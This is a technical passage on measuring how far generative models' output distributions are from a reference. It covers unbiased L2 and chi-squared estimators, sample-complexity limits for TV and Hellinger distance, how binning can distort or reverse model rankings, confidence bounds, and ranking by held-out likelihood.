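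Frongillo and colleagues remove the L2 bias by subtracting an estimate of the variance, which they can compute from two draws on. Written with counts, where c(x) is the number of times outcome x appears, the corrected estimate is

L2² ≈ Σ [ c(x)(c(x) − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − 2p(x)·c(x)/N + p(x)² ]

The first term sums to the share of pairs of draws that match, which estimates the model's collision probability. The full estimate is unbiased for every N ≥ 2. For a perfect model it averages zero, so it is often negative. An evaluator should keep the negative values, because rounding them up to zero makes the estimate biased.

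### Which distances allow an unbiased estimate

The same correction is not available for TV or Hellinger distance, because neither is a polynomial in the model's probabilities. Frongillo and colleagues prove that a score computed from a fixed number of draws can equal a distance on average, for every possible model, only if the distance is such a polynomial. The score needs as many draws as the polynomial's degree.

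The probability of any particular sequence of N draws is a product of N of the numbers q(x). The average of any score is the sum, over all possible sequences, of the score times that product, so it is a polynomial in the q(x) of degree at most N. No other quantity has an unbiased estimate from N draws. Conversely, every product of at most N probabilities has an unbiased estimate, so every polynomial of degree at most N does too. For q(x)², the estimate is c(x)(c(x) − 1)/(N(N − 1)), as in the formula above.

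L2² is a polynomial of degree two in q, so two draws from the model are enough for an unbiased estimate. H² contains √q(x) and TV contains |p(x) − q(x)|. Neither is a polynomial in q, so no fixed sample size gives an unbiased estimate of either. The one exception is TV when the reference puts all its probability on a single outcome. TV is then the model's probability of producing any other outcome, and the observed frequency of other outcomes estimates it without bias.

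The theorem assumes that the evaluator fixes N in advance. Frongillo and colleagues avoid this restriction by drawing N from a Poisson distribution, which allows unbiased estimates of some infinite power series, including the cross-entropy. The same construction is no use for ranking by H². It works in principle, because √q is a power series in 1 − q, but the estimate has infinite variance, since an occasional run with unusually many draws gives an enormous value.

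A more practical way around the theorem is to choose a polynomial that resembles Hellinger distance. With p known, the χ² from the earlier batch calculation, Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x), has degree two in q, and its unbiased estimate is

χ² ≈ Σ c(x)(c(x) − 1)/(N(N − 1)·p(x)) − 1

When all relative errors are small, χ² is about 8H². Model C's χ² is 0.0204, between A's 0.0072 and B's 0.0288. This order differs from the Hellinger order because a missing outcome adds only p(x)/8 to χ²/8 but p(x)/2 to H². χ² is infinite when the model produces an outcome with p(x) = 0, so the evaluator has to leave out the symbol for invalid replies and report the share of invalid replies separately.

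### How many draws a comparison takes

Daskalakis and colleagues studied which distances can be tested with few samples, and they give the number of samples needed for two kinds of question. The entries omit constant factors and assume a test that is correct with probability at least 2/3.

| Question | TV | Hellinger | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is q equal to p, or at least ε away? | √n/ε² | √n/ε² | 1/ε² |
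| Is q within about half of ε, or at least ε away? | n/log n | n/log n | 1/ε² |

The entries n/log n hold for a fixed ε and hide how the cost grows as ε shrinks.

Testing equality takes few samples because a statistic like the χ² estimate adds up small deviations over all outcomes, and the total can exceed the noise even when no single frequency looks wrong. A large total shows that the model has errors but not how large its TV is. Ranking requires that size, because every candidate has errors, so the second row applies.

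Daskalakis and colleagues find that the jump in the number of samples needed depends on which kind of closeness the test must accept. If "close" means a small χ² divergence and "far" means a large Hellinger distance, √n/ε² samples still suffice. If "close" means a small KL divergence, the test already needs n/log n samples. This surprised them because χ² and KL agree up to a constant for small errors.

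Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, fill in the range between the two rows for TV. They measure distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice TV. To distinguish a distance of at most ε₁ from one of at least ε₂, a test needs about

√n/ε₂² + n·max(r, r²) draws, with r = ε₁/ε₂²,

up to constants and a factor of log n in the second term. They had expected the cost to depend on the ratio ε₁/ε₂, and found that it depends on r instead. Separating a TV of 0.03 from one of 0.06 means ε₁ = 0.06 and ε₂ = 0.12, so r is about 4.2. For the running reference the first term is 2,200 and the second 17,500. For a space of 46,656 outcomes, like the one that Regol and colleagues built, they are 15,000 and 810,000.

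If ε₁ is at most the smaller of 1/√n and ε₂/n^¼, the second term of the formula is negligible, and the comparison needs about as many samples as an equality test. With n = 1,010, a test can therefore distinguish a TV below about 0.01 from a TV above 0.06 with that many samples. Picking out one excellent model among poor ones takes far fewer samples than ordering several mediocre ones.

These are worst cases over all references. Canonne and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for a particular p depends on how its probability is spread after removing the least likely outcomes, up to a total probability of about ε₂. A reference with a few heavy outcomes and a negligible tail needs far fewer samples than a uniform one with the same number of outcomes. An evaluator can also reduce the number of samples needed by merging rare outcomes into groups, but will then miss errors within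 a group.

### Why L2's low price misleads

The L2 column of the table does not contain n, which makes L2 look like a good choice when draws are hard to get. For uniform references, Waggoner shows that the number of draws needed to detect an L2 gap of ε even falls as the number of outcomes n grows. It is about 1/(√n·ε²) until n reaches 1/ε², and stays at about 1/ε beyond that. For ε = 0.1, this is about 70 draws for a coin and 10 for a space of 100 outcomes, up to constants.

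With the L2 threshold ε fixed, the test needs fewer samples as n grows because the same L2 gap allows a larger TV, so the models it has to detect can be worse. At an L2 of 0.1, TV is 0.07 for a coin and can reach 0.5 on 100 outcomes.

If the fault is held fixed instead, L2 sometimes needs more samples than the other distances. For the running reference, suppose the evaluator wants the corrected estimate to reach three times its standard error under a perfect model.

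| Model | Draws needed with L2² | Draws needed with χ² |
|---|---|---|
| A, common outcomes wrong by 12% | 1,800 | 19,000 |
| B, rare outcomes wrong by 24% | 45,000 | 4,700 |

L2 needs a tenth as many draws to detect Model A's errors and ten times as many to detect Model B's. The number of draws needed scales as 1/ε² for both models, but ε is 0.019 for A and 0.0038 for B. An evaluator who stops at 10,000 draws because the L2 estimates have stabilized will usually miss B's errors, even though they involve twice as much probability as A's.

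### Better estimators and smoothing

Some estimators of TV have a smaller worst-case error than the plug-in. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) show in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* that for a known p the plug-in's worst-case error is proportional to the sum over outcomes of min(p(x), √(p(x)/N)). For the running reference and 10,000 draws the sum is 0.246, and their bounds put the worst root-mean-square error in TV between 0.087 and 0.246. They also construct an estimator whose error has the same form, but with N·ln N in place of N. Up to constant factors, its worst-case error with 10,000 draws matches the plug-in's with about 92,000. They prove that, for almost any fixed p, no estimator can reduce this error by more than a constant factor.

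Their method uses polynomials for the reason suggested by the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues. It splits the outcomes into two groups, depending on whether an outcome's frequency clearly differs from p(x).

- If it does, the sign of q(x) − p(x) is no longer in doubt, and the plain difference is an unbiased estimate of the gap.
- If it does not, the kink in |q(x) − p(x)| causes the bias. The method replaces the absolute value near the kink with a polynomial that fits it closely, and estimates the polynomial without bias. What remains is the error of the fit.

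A higher-degree polynomial fits better but amplifies the noise, so the degree can grow only like ln N. The settings from Jiao and colleagues' experiments give a degree of about ten for 10,000 draws. They tested the method on 10,000 outcomes, estimating the distance to the uniform distribution for several true distributions. It had a lower error than the plug-in in every case and performed about as well as two other specialised estimators. The method improves ranking only to a limited extent, because the constants are not small and its remaining bias differs between models. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) extends the approach to Hellinger distance when both distributions are sampled, and shows that consistent estimation then requires many more than n/ln n draws from each.

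Smoothing is simpler and more popular. Instead of c(x)/N, where c(x) is the number of times x appeared in N samples, the evaluator uses (c(x) + b)/(N + nb), where n is the number of possible outcomes. This gives unseen outcomes some probability. With b = ½ it is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. The Good–Turing estimator instead uses the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of the unseen ones. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues) studies both estimators for scores built from KL divergence. Unseen outcomes make two distributions look further apart than they are, and smoothing reduces this error most when n is large compared with N.

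Their proofs do not cover TV, L2 or Hellinger distance, and the results do not fully carry over. On the running reference with 10,000 draws, adding ½ to every count lowers the Hellinger floor from 0.121 to 0.109 but raises the TV floor slightly, from 0.096 to 0.098. The TV floor rises because smoothing pulls the frequencies towards the uniform distribution, which takes probability from the ten common outcomes. Jiao and colleagues prove more generally that improving the estimate of q without using p, and then computing TV from it, gives the same worst-case rate as the plain plug-in, so an estimator has to use p to improve on that rate.

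Smoothing towards the known distribution p is a mistake here because it pulls every model's score towards zero, especially the scores of models with few draws.

### Comparing two models

The plug-in estimate depends strongly on N, so all models need the same number of draws for a fair comparison. A perfect model with 1,000 draws has a plug-in TV of 0.33, so it ranks behind Model B, which has 0.109 with 10,000 draws. If the sample sizes differ, the evaluator can discard draws at random until they match, or use the corrected L2² or χ² estimates, whose averages do not depend on N.

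Because p is known, the evaluator can simulate the noise floor instead of relying on formulas, by drawing N outcomes from p, computing their plug-in distance to p, and repeating this a thousand times. The average of these distances is the floor, and their 95th percentile is a threshold for calling a model imperfect. For the running reference and 10,000 draws, the TV threshold is about 0.101, which models A, B and C will all usually exceed.

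The simulation also tests whether the draws are independent. If a model sees its earlier answers in the same conversation, it may spread its choices more evenly than independent draws would. A score far below the floor is a sign of this dependence rather than of an unusually good model.

A score below the threshold does not show that a model is good, since the sample may be too small to reveal its errors. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) makes this point about tests of equality in general and calls for confidence bounds on the distance instead. The paper finds that when both distributions are sampled, lower bounds on TV are fairly easy to get, because the gap in probability on any fixed event is a lower bound, but useful upper bounds can be impossible. For continuous data, every sample consists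 of distinct values, so the data cannot rule out that the two distributions never overlap. Any valid upper bound must therefore almost always equal 1, even if the distributions are identical.

When the outcome space is finite and p is known, the evaluator can compute both an upper and a lower bound. For the lower bound, they use half of the sample to pick outcomes that the model seems to over-produce, and the other half to estimate how much more often the model produces them than p does. Using the same draws for both steps would count sampling noise as model error. With 10,000 draws and 95 per cent confidence, this method typically gives a lower bound of about 0.020 for Model A and 0.008 for Model B. B's errors are again harder to find, because the 5,000 draws used to pick outcomes are too few to identify the rare ones it favours.

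The triangle inequality gives the upper bound, since the true TV is at most the plug-in TV plus the TV between the frequencies and q. That second distance averages at most ½√(n/N), and changing one draw changes it by at most 1/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, it therefore exceeds ½√(n/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at most δ. With 10,000 draws, even a perfect model typically gets an upper bound of 0.27.

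With a million draws per model, the two bounds can settle the order of A and B:

- Model A's plug-in TV is 0.039. Adding 0.016 for the average error and 0.001 for bad luck gives an upper bound of 0.056.
- For Model B, half a million draws identify nearly all the outcomes it over-produces. The other half estimate the gap on them at 0.060, with a standard error of 0.0007, which gives a lower bound of 0.059.

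Each bound fails at most 2.5 per cent of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that A has the lower TV. The method is cautious, and fewer draws may be enough to show the true order.

The bootstrap, the usual way to get an interval, fails for plug-in TV. It draws new samples from the observed frequencies and recomputes the distance each time, which adds sampling noise to the noise already in those frequencies. For a perfect model with 10,000 draws, the bootstrap values centre on about 0.135, although the plug-in estimate is 0.096 and the true TV is zero. A 95 per cent interval taken from those values contains neither the plug-in estimate nor the true TV.

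For L2, an interval on the difference between two models is straightforward because the corrected estimates are unbiased. The evaluator can split each sample into, say, 20 batches, compute the difference in corrected L2² for each pair of batches, and estimate the standard error from the spread of the 20 differences. For A and B with 10,000 draws each, the difference is 0.00035. Its standard error is about 0.00016 with 20 batches and 0.00009 with all the draws together, because batching omits matches between draws in different batches. Using all the draws together, B is better than A under L2 by nearly four standard errors. Separating B from C, whose L2² values are 0.0000144 and 0.0000205, takes far more data. With a million draws each, the gap is a little over five standard errors.

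## Merging outcomes when the space is too large

Ordering models A and B takes about a million draws from each on a space of only 1,010 outcomes, and generators of text or proteins have far more possible outputs. *Bit-Level Discrete Diffusion with Markov Probabilistic Models* (2025) tests generators on strings of up to 16 bits. It uses a variant of the Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence or Hellinger distance, citing the number of possible strings, which doubles with every bit.

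In binning, the evaluator merges outcomes into a few bins, adds up p and q within each bin, and computes the same distance on the totals. Florence Regol and Mark Coates of McGill University developed this approach in a series of papers, during which they changed which distance they used.

### The 2022 method

In the benchmark that Regol and colleagues built, outcomes with the same reference probability form a *level*, and there are only a few levels. The method starts with one bin for each of the s levels and adds bins one at a time until there are 2s. Each new bin comes from splitting a level in two, in the way that maximizes the distance between the binned model and the binned reference. The best split separates the outcomes that the model over-produces from those it under-produces. At each step, a statistical test checks whether the binned distance is below a tolerance of 0.1. A model's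 score is the number of bins at which it first fails, so a higher score is better.

Regol and colleagues use TV to choose the bins and to check the final ranking, but the test in between uses the sum of squared differences, which they call "more practical to test for". They took the test from *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010), which estimates squared L2 by counting coincidences, as in the collision formula given earlier. Since p is known, they replace the counts for p with exact values.

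L2 can be estimated from few samples even on a large space, but this advantage matters little here. Binning has already reduced the space to at most eight bins, where TV can also be estimated from few samples.

Mixing the distances also makes the tolerance ambiguous. The paper's text applies it to the sum of squares, while the printed algorithm applies it to TV. If a model has one bin that is too high by t and another that is too low by t, a tolerance of 0.1 allows t up to 0.10 for TV, 0.07 for L2, and 0.22 for the sum of squares. The paper also mislabels that sum as Hellinger distance, as noted earlier, which adds to the confusion because merging affects Hellinger distance and L2 differently.

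Another problem, unrelated to L2, is that the method uses the observed frequencies to choose the bins and then tests the model on the same draws. With 2s bins, no over-produced outcome shares a bin with an under-produced one, so the binned plug-in TV equals the plug-in TV on the full space, including its noise floor. One experiment used 1,000 draws from each of four artificial models, with about 720 possible outcomes under the reference. In that setting, even a perfect model would have a plug-in TV of about 0.35, while the true TVs of the four models were 0, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The method still consistently ranked the models correctly, probably because the noise was similar for all four. Random bins did worse.

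### What merging does to each distance

Merging can never raise TV. Take a bin S and write δ(x) for q(x) − p(x). The gap between the bin's two totals is |Σ δ(x)| over the outcomes in S, and by the triangle inequality this is at most Σ |δ(x)|. Adding up over all bins and halving gives

TV after merging ≤ TV before merging

Merging leaves TV unchanged when no bin contains both over-produced and under-produced outcomes. Otherwise, errors cancel within bins, and the merged TV is too low by the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the bin's total excess and total shortfall.

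Merging outcomes cannot increase Hellinger distance either, because the Cauchy–Schwarz bound given earlier for a single event applies to every bin. The distance stays the same if the ratio q(x)/p(x) is constant within each bin.

Merging outcomes can raise or lower L2. Merging two outcomes with errors δ₁ and δ₂ replaces δ₁² + δ₂² with (δ₁ + δ₂)² in the squared distance, a change of 2δ₁δ₂, so L2 falls when the errors have opposite signs and rises when they have the same sign. Suppose one bin holds the 500 rare outcomes that model B over-produces and another holds the 500 that it under-produces. The 500 errors of 0.00012 in each bin then add up to a single error of 0.06. L2 rises from 0.0038 to 0.085, while TV stays at 0.060 and H at 0.061. This moves B from the lowest L2 of the three models to the highest.

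This problem cannot arise with only two outcomes, because L2 then equals √2·TV. *Information Measures* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) shows that with three or more outcomes, but not with two, the f-divergences are the only divergences that add up one term per outcome and never rise when detail is lost.

Merging outcomes into random bins can shrink TV but roughly preserves L2. *Private Distribution Testing with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2023) summarises a result from *Domain Compression and its Application to Randomness-Optimal Distributed Goodness-of-Fit* (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2019) that merging n outcomes into k random bins preserves TV up to a factor of about √(k/n). *Distributed Simulation and Distributed Inference* (2018) proves that a random partition into equal-sized bins roughly preserves L2 with constant probability. If the two distributions differ by δ₁ and δ₂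 on two outcomes, merging those outcomes adds a cross term 2δ₁δ₂ to L2². These terms mostly cancel when the bins are random, so L2² stays about the same.

If we split Model B's rare outcomes into two random halves and merge each half into one bin, the over-produced and under-produced outcomes nearly balance in each bin. The binned TV therefore averages 0.0015, a fortieth of the true value. The binned L2 is typically about 0.0027, compared with 0.0038 before merging.

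### Why the switch to TV matters

If a model's binned TV is 0.05, its TV on the full space is at least 0.05, whatever the bins are. A model that fails a TV threshold on the bins therefore also fails it on the full space. Binned L2 is not a lower bound on full-space L2, as Model B shows, but it does give a weaker lower bound on full-space TV. Since L2 ≤ √2·TV holds on the bins as well, a binned L2 of 0.05 implies a full-space TV of at least 0.035.

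Splitting a bin also never lowers TV, but it can lower L2, so a model that fails the 2022 test with four bins might have passed with five.

In their 2024 paper, Regol and Coates use TV throughout. They also no longer choose the bins from the model's draws, which allows them to prove a confidence bound. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) gives the general principle that samples are enough to estimate any bounded test fixed in advance, such as the probability of a bin.

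### The 2024 algorithm

The evaluator supplies the procedure with the reference p, N draws from the model, an error margin ε, a failure probability δ and a tolerance Δ.

1. Group the outcomes by their reference probability. Start with the most probable outcome and put it in a group with every outcome whose probability is within Δ of it. Repeat with the outcomes that remain. This yields the smallest possible number of groups. In the experiments Δ is close to zero, so the groups are the levels of p, and the impossible outcomes form a group of their own.
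2. Draw N outcomes from the model and count how many fall in each group.
3. Compute the plug-in TV between the group frequencies and the group totals of p.
4. Pick at random a group with more than one outcome, split it randomly into two equal halves, and compute the plug-in TV again.
5. Repeat step 4 until the number of bins reaches ε²N, rounded down. With ε = 0.01 and N = 100,000 this is ten bins.
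6. Run the random splitting 50 times and average the plug-in TV at each number of bins.

The result is a list of averages, one for each number of bins k. Regol and Coates also report the slope of a straight line fitted to the list, the share of the model's draws that are impossible under p, and the model's excess probability on the most probable bin. For the TV with k bins, they prove that the plug-in value is within ε of the true binned value with probability at least 1 − δ if

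ε ≥ max( √(k/N), √(2 ln(2/δ)/N) )

This follows from the same argument as the earlier upper bound on TV, with k bins in place of n outcomes. The average error and the allowance for bad luck are each at most half of one of the two terms, so their sum is at most the larger term. The bound also holds for the average over 50 splittings, because all 50 use the same draws.

Up to 2 ln(2/δ) bins, the second term is larger, so adding bins does not reduce accuracy. For δ = 0.05 this limit is 7.4, and Regol and Coates use seven bins for their main score. With 100,000 draws, seven bins and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.0084. An evaluator can say that one model is better than another on the bins if their scores differ by more than 2ε, here 1.7 percentage points. Since each interval holds with probability 0.9 and the two samples are independent, the confidence is 0.9², or about 80 per cent.

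*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing the number of bins, where too few lose structure and too many increase the noise. It proves that for real-valued data, some partition into k bins loses at most a constant divided by k. Nearby real numbers can share a bin with little loss, but unordered outcomes have no neighbours, so an evaluator who doesn't already know where the model errs has no comparable guarantee.

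### Ten billion outcomes with known errors

Regol and Coates first tested the method on artificial models with errors they had chosen. The space has 10¹⁰ outcomes. Under p, 97 per cent of them are impossible, and the rest fall into four equal levels. Each model has a stated TV of 5, 7 or 10 per cent, and changes the probabilities of up to 30 per cent of the possible outcomes. In the "flat" case, the model moves probability from outcomes in the bottom level to outcomes in the top level. In the "high/low" case, it raises some outcomes and lowers others of similar probability. The table gives binned TV in per cent, from 100,000 draws, and the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better.

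| Stated TV | Flat, 7 bins | High/low, 5 bins | High/low, 7 bins | High/low, negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 22.789 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 22.805 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 22.803 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 22.811 |

Binned TV ranks the models in the intended order in both cases. Likelihood reverses the 5 and 7 per cent models in the high/low case, which Regol and Coates count as a failure of likelihood. The reversal may only reflect a difference between TV and KL, since likelihood ranks models by KL. An error of a given size adds more to KL on a rare outcome than on a common one, so a model that misplaces more probability can have a lower KL.

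The order of the binned values is more reassuring than their size. In the high/low case they are only 0.9 to 1.5 per cent, against stated errors of 5 to 10 per cent, so seven bins capture about a sixth of the error. The stated errors may be too large, because the recipes in the paper's appendix move only half of the stated amount, which would make the true TVs 2.5, 3.5 and 5 per cent. The flat results support these smaller figures. In the flat case all errors within a level have the same sign, so merging hides nothing, and the binned values are still only about half of the stated errors. Even if the smaller figures are right, seven bins miss about two thirds of the error in the high/low case. The intervals for the high/low models also overlap, so the bound does not confirm their order at this sample size.

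The rise from five to seven bins in the high/low case is hard to explain. If the splits had assigned each outcome to a half at random, then by the √(k/n) rule, eight bins on 300 million possible outcomes would keep about 1/6,000 of the TV, too little to notice. The splits probably kept blocks of similarly perturbed outcomes together. A real model's errors may be scattered through each level, in which case the binned TV could stay near zero however large the true error is.

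Regol and Coates interpret a slope near zero as a sign that the error is evenly spread and a positive slope as a sign that it is concentrated. The recipes suggest instead that the slope is zero when errors within a bin have the same sign and positive when splitting the bin separates errors that had cancelled.

### Four trained models

To compare binned scores with full-space ones, Regol and Coates also trained four models on a space small enough to score in full. The outcomes are the 46,656 sequences of six symbols from an alphabet of six. Only the 720 permutations, in which no symbol repeats, have nonzero probability. The 360 permutations whose first symbol precedes the last in a fixed order are each three times as probable as each of the other 360.

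| Model | TV on the full space | TV, 3 bins | TV, 7 bins | Impossible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMCD | 14.9% | 3.9% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| argmaxAR | 17.1% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| CDM | 18.3% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| CNF | 28.1% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 5.1% |

*Diffusing Gaussian Mixtures for Generating Categorical Data* (Regol and Coates, 2023) introduced GMCD, the evaluators' own model, along with an earlier synthetic test. GMCD represents each symbol as a point on a sphere, as far as possible from the other points, and learns to recover the points from random noise. CDM also learns to remove noise, but works on the symbols directly. CNF and argmaxAR are normalizing flows, which turn simple noise into data through reversible steps.

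The models rank the same on the bins as on the full space, but the share of each model's TV that remains after binning varies widely. With seven bins, 35 per cent of GMCD's TV and nearly all of CNF's remain. CNF did not learn that some permutations are more probable than others. A model that gave all 720 permutations the same probability and produced impossible sequences 5.1 per cent of the time would have a TV of 27.6 per cent on three bins, almost exactly CNF's score. Grouping by level is ideal for detecting this error, but it hides much of GMCD's, which lies within the levels. GMCD's lead over argmaxAR therefore grows from 2.2 points on the full space to 3.6 on seven bins.

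The full-space figures are also estimates. With 100,000 draws, even a perfect model would have a plug-in TV of about 3 per cent on the full space. That is small enough for the figures to be a useful check, but the noise makes the gaps between the first three models less certain than they look.

Regol and Coates state that GMCD and argmaxAR beat both CDM and CNF with 80 per cent confidence at three to seven bins. The figures in their table support this only up to six bins. At seven, argmaxAR leads CDM by 1.4 points, but the bound requires 1.7. Likelihood could not separate these two models either, and GMCD does not provide a likelihood. Precision and recall, adapted to these sequences, failed to identify CNF as the worst model, because CNF produces possible outcomes about as reliably as the others.

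In an extension to real data, Regol and Coates trained a Transformer on a family of proteins, drew 100,000 sequences from it, and used these as the entire support of a new reference distribution. With four bins, GMCD had a TV of 0.244 and CDM 0.279. With seven bins, the values were 0.628 and 0.631, a gap far smaller than the bound requires. Both scores more than doubled with three extra bins, so neither set of figures is likely to be close to the true TV.

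### How merging can reverse a ranking

Regol and Coates acknowledge that a better binned score does not guarantee a better model. An example with four outcomes shows why. The reference distribution gives each outcome probability 0.25.

| Outcome | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| d | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| TV | 0.20 | 0.10 |

E is closer to the reference, but merging a with b and c with d reverses the ranking. D then gives each bin 0.5, which matches the reference exactly, so its TV falls to zero. E gives the bins 0.6 and 0.4, so its TV stays at 0.10. This happens because merging hides more of D's error than of E's, and the difference is larger than the true gap between the models.

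Averaging over random bins, as the 2024 method does, restores the correct order in this example. There are three ways to split the four outcomes into two pairs. D's binned TV is 0 in two of them and 0.20 in the third, for an average of 0.067, while E's average is 0.033.

But every splitting starts with the levels of p, so the method does not choose all of its bins at random. In the running reference, these levels are the ten common outcomes and the 1,000 rare ones. The next table gives exact binned TVs for those two bins and for the four bins made by splitting each level once into random halves.

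| Model | True TV | 2 bins | 4 bins, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| B | 0.060 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0102 | 0.0102 |

With four bins, the ranking is the reverse of the true one, and drawing more random splits would not change it. The errors of A and B cancel within a level. C moves some probability from the rare level to the common one, so it is the only model whose error shows up in the two starting bins. Regol and Coates say that their method favours models whose errors are spread evenly across each level and penalises those whose accuracy depends on how probable an outcome is. They consider this bias reasonable, and it is if the main worry is a model that exaggerates or flattens the differences between common and rare outcomes. But it gives the wrong ranking for these three models, while the plug-in TV on all 1,010 outcomes, with the same 100,000 draws,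 has averages in the correct order.

Evaluators often merge outcomes without calling it binning, for example when they check the symbol frequencies at each position of a sequence. Kumar and Deb (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions*, compared four networks on sequences of eight symbols from an alphabet of three, in which neighbouring symbols tend to agree. A network called LSE had the lowest TV when measured one position at a time, 0.027, but the highest on whole sequences, 0.337. It also had the highest TV on neighbouring pairs, 0.138, compared with 0.074 for the best network.

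LSE does well on single positions because of its design. It treats the three symbols alike, so each appears a third of the time at every position. The reference has the same symmetry, so LSE is correct on single positions however badly it learns the dependence between neighbours. Its score of 0.027 is about what sampling noise alone would produce with the 512 sequences that Kumar and Deb generated. They also tested sequences of 32 symbols, of which there are about 2 × 10¹⁵. No one can measure the plug-in TV on whole sequences at that size, and a table of merged distances would not show that a network like LSE had ranked first because of its symmetry.

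## When the reference is known only through samples

The methods so far have used exact values of p. An evaluator with a set of held-out documents, photographs or patient records has only draws from p. If the evaluator can still read the models' probabilities, as with an open language model scored on held-out text, unbiased rankings remain possible for KL divergence and squared L2, but not for TV or Hellinger distance.

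### Where the unknown term cancels

KL divergence splits into two sums:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x)

The first sum is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so it disappears from the difference between two models. With E_p standing for the average over draws from the reference,

KL(p, q₁) − KL(p, q₂) = E_p[ log q₂(x) − log q₁(x) ]

The evaluator computes the log-probability of each held-out draw under both models and averages the differences. This average is an unbiased estimate of the expected difference at any sample size. It ranks the models the same way as held-out likelihood or perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability.

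Squared L2 behaves the same way. In the expansion used earlier, Σ p(x)² is unknown but common to all models, and Σ p(x)·q(x) is the average of q(x) over draws from p. Therefore

L2²(p, q₁) − L2²(p, q₂) = Σ q₁(x)² − Σ q₂(x)² − 2·E_p[ q₁(x) − q₂(x) ]

The first two sums need no data from p. Averaging the quadratic score described earlier over the held-out draws gives the same formula.

For Models A and B, the difference is again 0.00035 in B's favour. With 10,000 draws from the reference, its standard error is about 0.000085, so L2 ranks B first by four standard errors. KL is 0.0036 for A and 0.0148 for B, and on the same draws it ranks A first by nearly six standard errors. Both comparisons are unbiased, and they disagree because L2 and KL rank the models differently. On long texts, the sums of squares are still as hard to estimate as before, so KL is the practical choice.

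### Why TV and Hellinger distance do not cancel

In both formulas, the difference between two models is an average over p of a quantity that depends only on the models. Such an average is linear in p, so if one reference is halfway between two others, its average is halfway between theirs. Comparing a fair coin with a coin that always lands heads shows that differences in TV and H² do not have this property.

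| Reference probability of heads | TV of fair coin minus TV of always-heads coin | Same difference for H² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.707 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.293 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.293 |

Linearity would require the middle row to be 0 for TV and −0.207 for H². Using several draws at a time doesn't help, because an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of draws exists only for polynomials in the sampled probabilities, by the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues. Neither difference is such a polynomial.

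*Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2026) proves that KL is the only f-divergence with this cancellation, up to a constant factor. The proof changes p slightly to find the condition that the cancellation places on the divergence's defining function. In terms of log ratios, the condition requires a continuous function h with h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b), so h must be a straight line. Working back from that line gives x·log x, the function that defines KL. The proof assumes that the defining function is continuously differentiable, so it covers Hellinger distance but not TV, whose function has a kink. The coin example covers TV. The theorem doesn't apply to L2, which is not an f-divergence.

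### Intervals for held-out likelihood

The difference between two KLs is much easier to estimate than either KL. For continuous data in d dimensions, Gao and colleagues cite a result that the best possible error for KL itself shrinks like N^(−2/d) with N draws, while the error of the difference shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension. The estimate of the difference is an average of the log ratio log(q₁(x)/q₂(x)) over the draws, so the usual normal interval applies if that log ratio has finite variance. For samples of 100 or fewer, Gao and colleagues adjust the interval for skewness and heavy tails.

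One test of the interval used ten-dimensional normal distributions. One model equalled the reference, and the other was shifted and stretched by an amount between 0.01 and 0.2. Over 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 draws each, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true difference about 90 per cent of the time. Intervals built by estimating each KL or Wasserstein distance separately and resampling did not. Two kernel-based methods had valid intervals but detected the better model less often. The test suits likelihood well because the log ratio of two normal distributions is quadratic and has finite variance.

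On CIFAR-10 images, Gao and colleagues compared a diffusion model run with 50 and with 100 denoising steps. The Fréchet Inception Distances were 4.67 and 4.16, with no indication of whether the gap was noise. The interval for the difference in average log-density put the 50-step version behind by 16.6 to 17.4, while an interval for a kernel-based score included zero. KL and the Fréchet distance give the same ranking for the diffusion models but opposite rankings for a normalizing flow and a variational autoencoder. The flow has the better Fréchet distance, 83 against 176, but is far worse under KL, where it trails the 100-step diffusion model by more than 118,000, compared with about 8,500 for the autoencoder.

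The method can also show that the difference between two models is small when it can't tell which is better. On lines of Wikipedia text, the interval for the difference between the largest GPT-2 model and a copy stored at 16-bit precision was −0.002 to 0.008 per line, compared with 68 to 72 for the smallest and largest GPT-2 models.

### Rare events that the sample misses

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* concludes that finite samples cannot reliably rank models by KL, even approximately, which seems to contradict the results above. Its definition of reliable is strict. A distance can be ranked within a factor c if one sample size, fixed in advance, works for every pair of models and every reference, meaning that with high probability the chosen model's distance is at most c times the other's, plus a small tolerance.

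KL fails for every c because of pairs of models like the following. Both models give a common outcome probability 0.999999. Model 1 gives nearly all the remaining millionth to outcome x, and Model 2 gives it to outcome y. Each gives the other's rare outcome a probability of about e^(−2,000,000). If the reference equals one of the models, the other has a KL of about 2. But 99 per cent of the time, 10,000 draws contain only the common outcome, so the evaluator has to guess. A wrong guess is harmless under TV because the two models are only a millionth apart.

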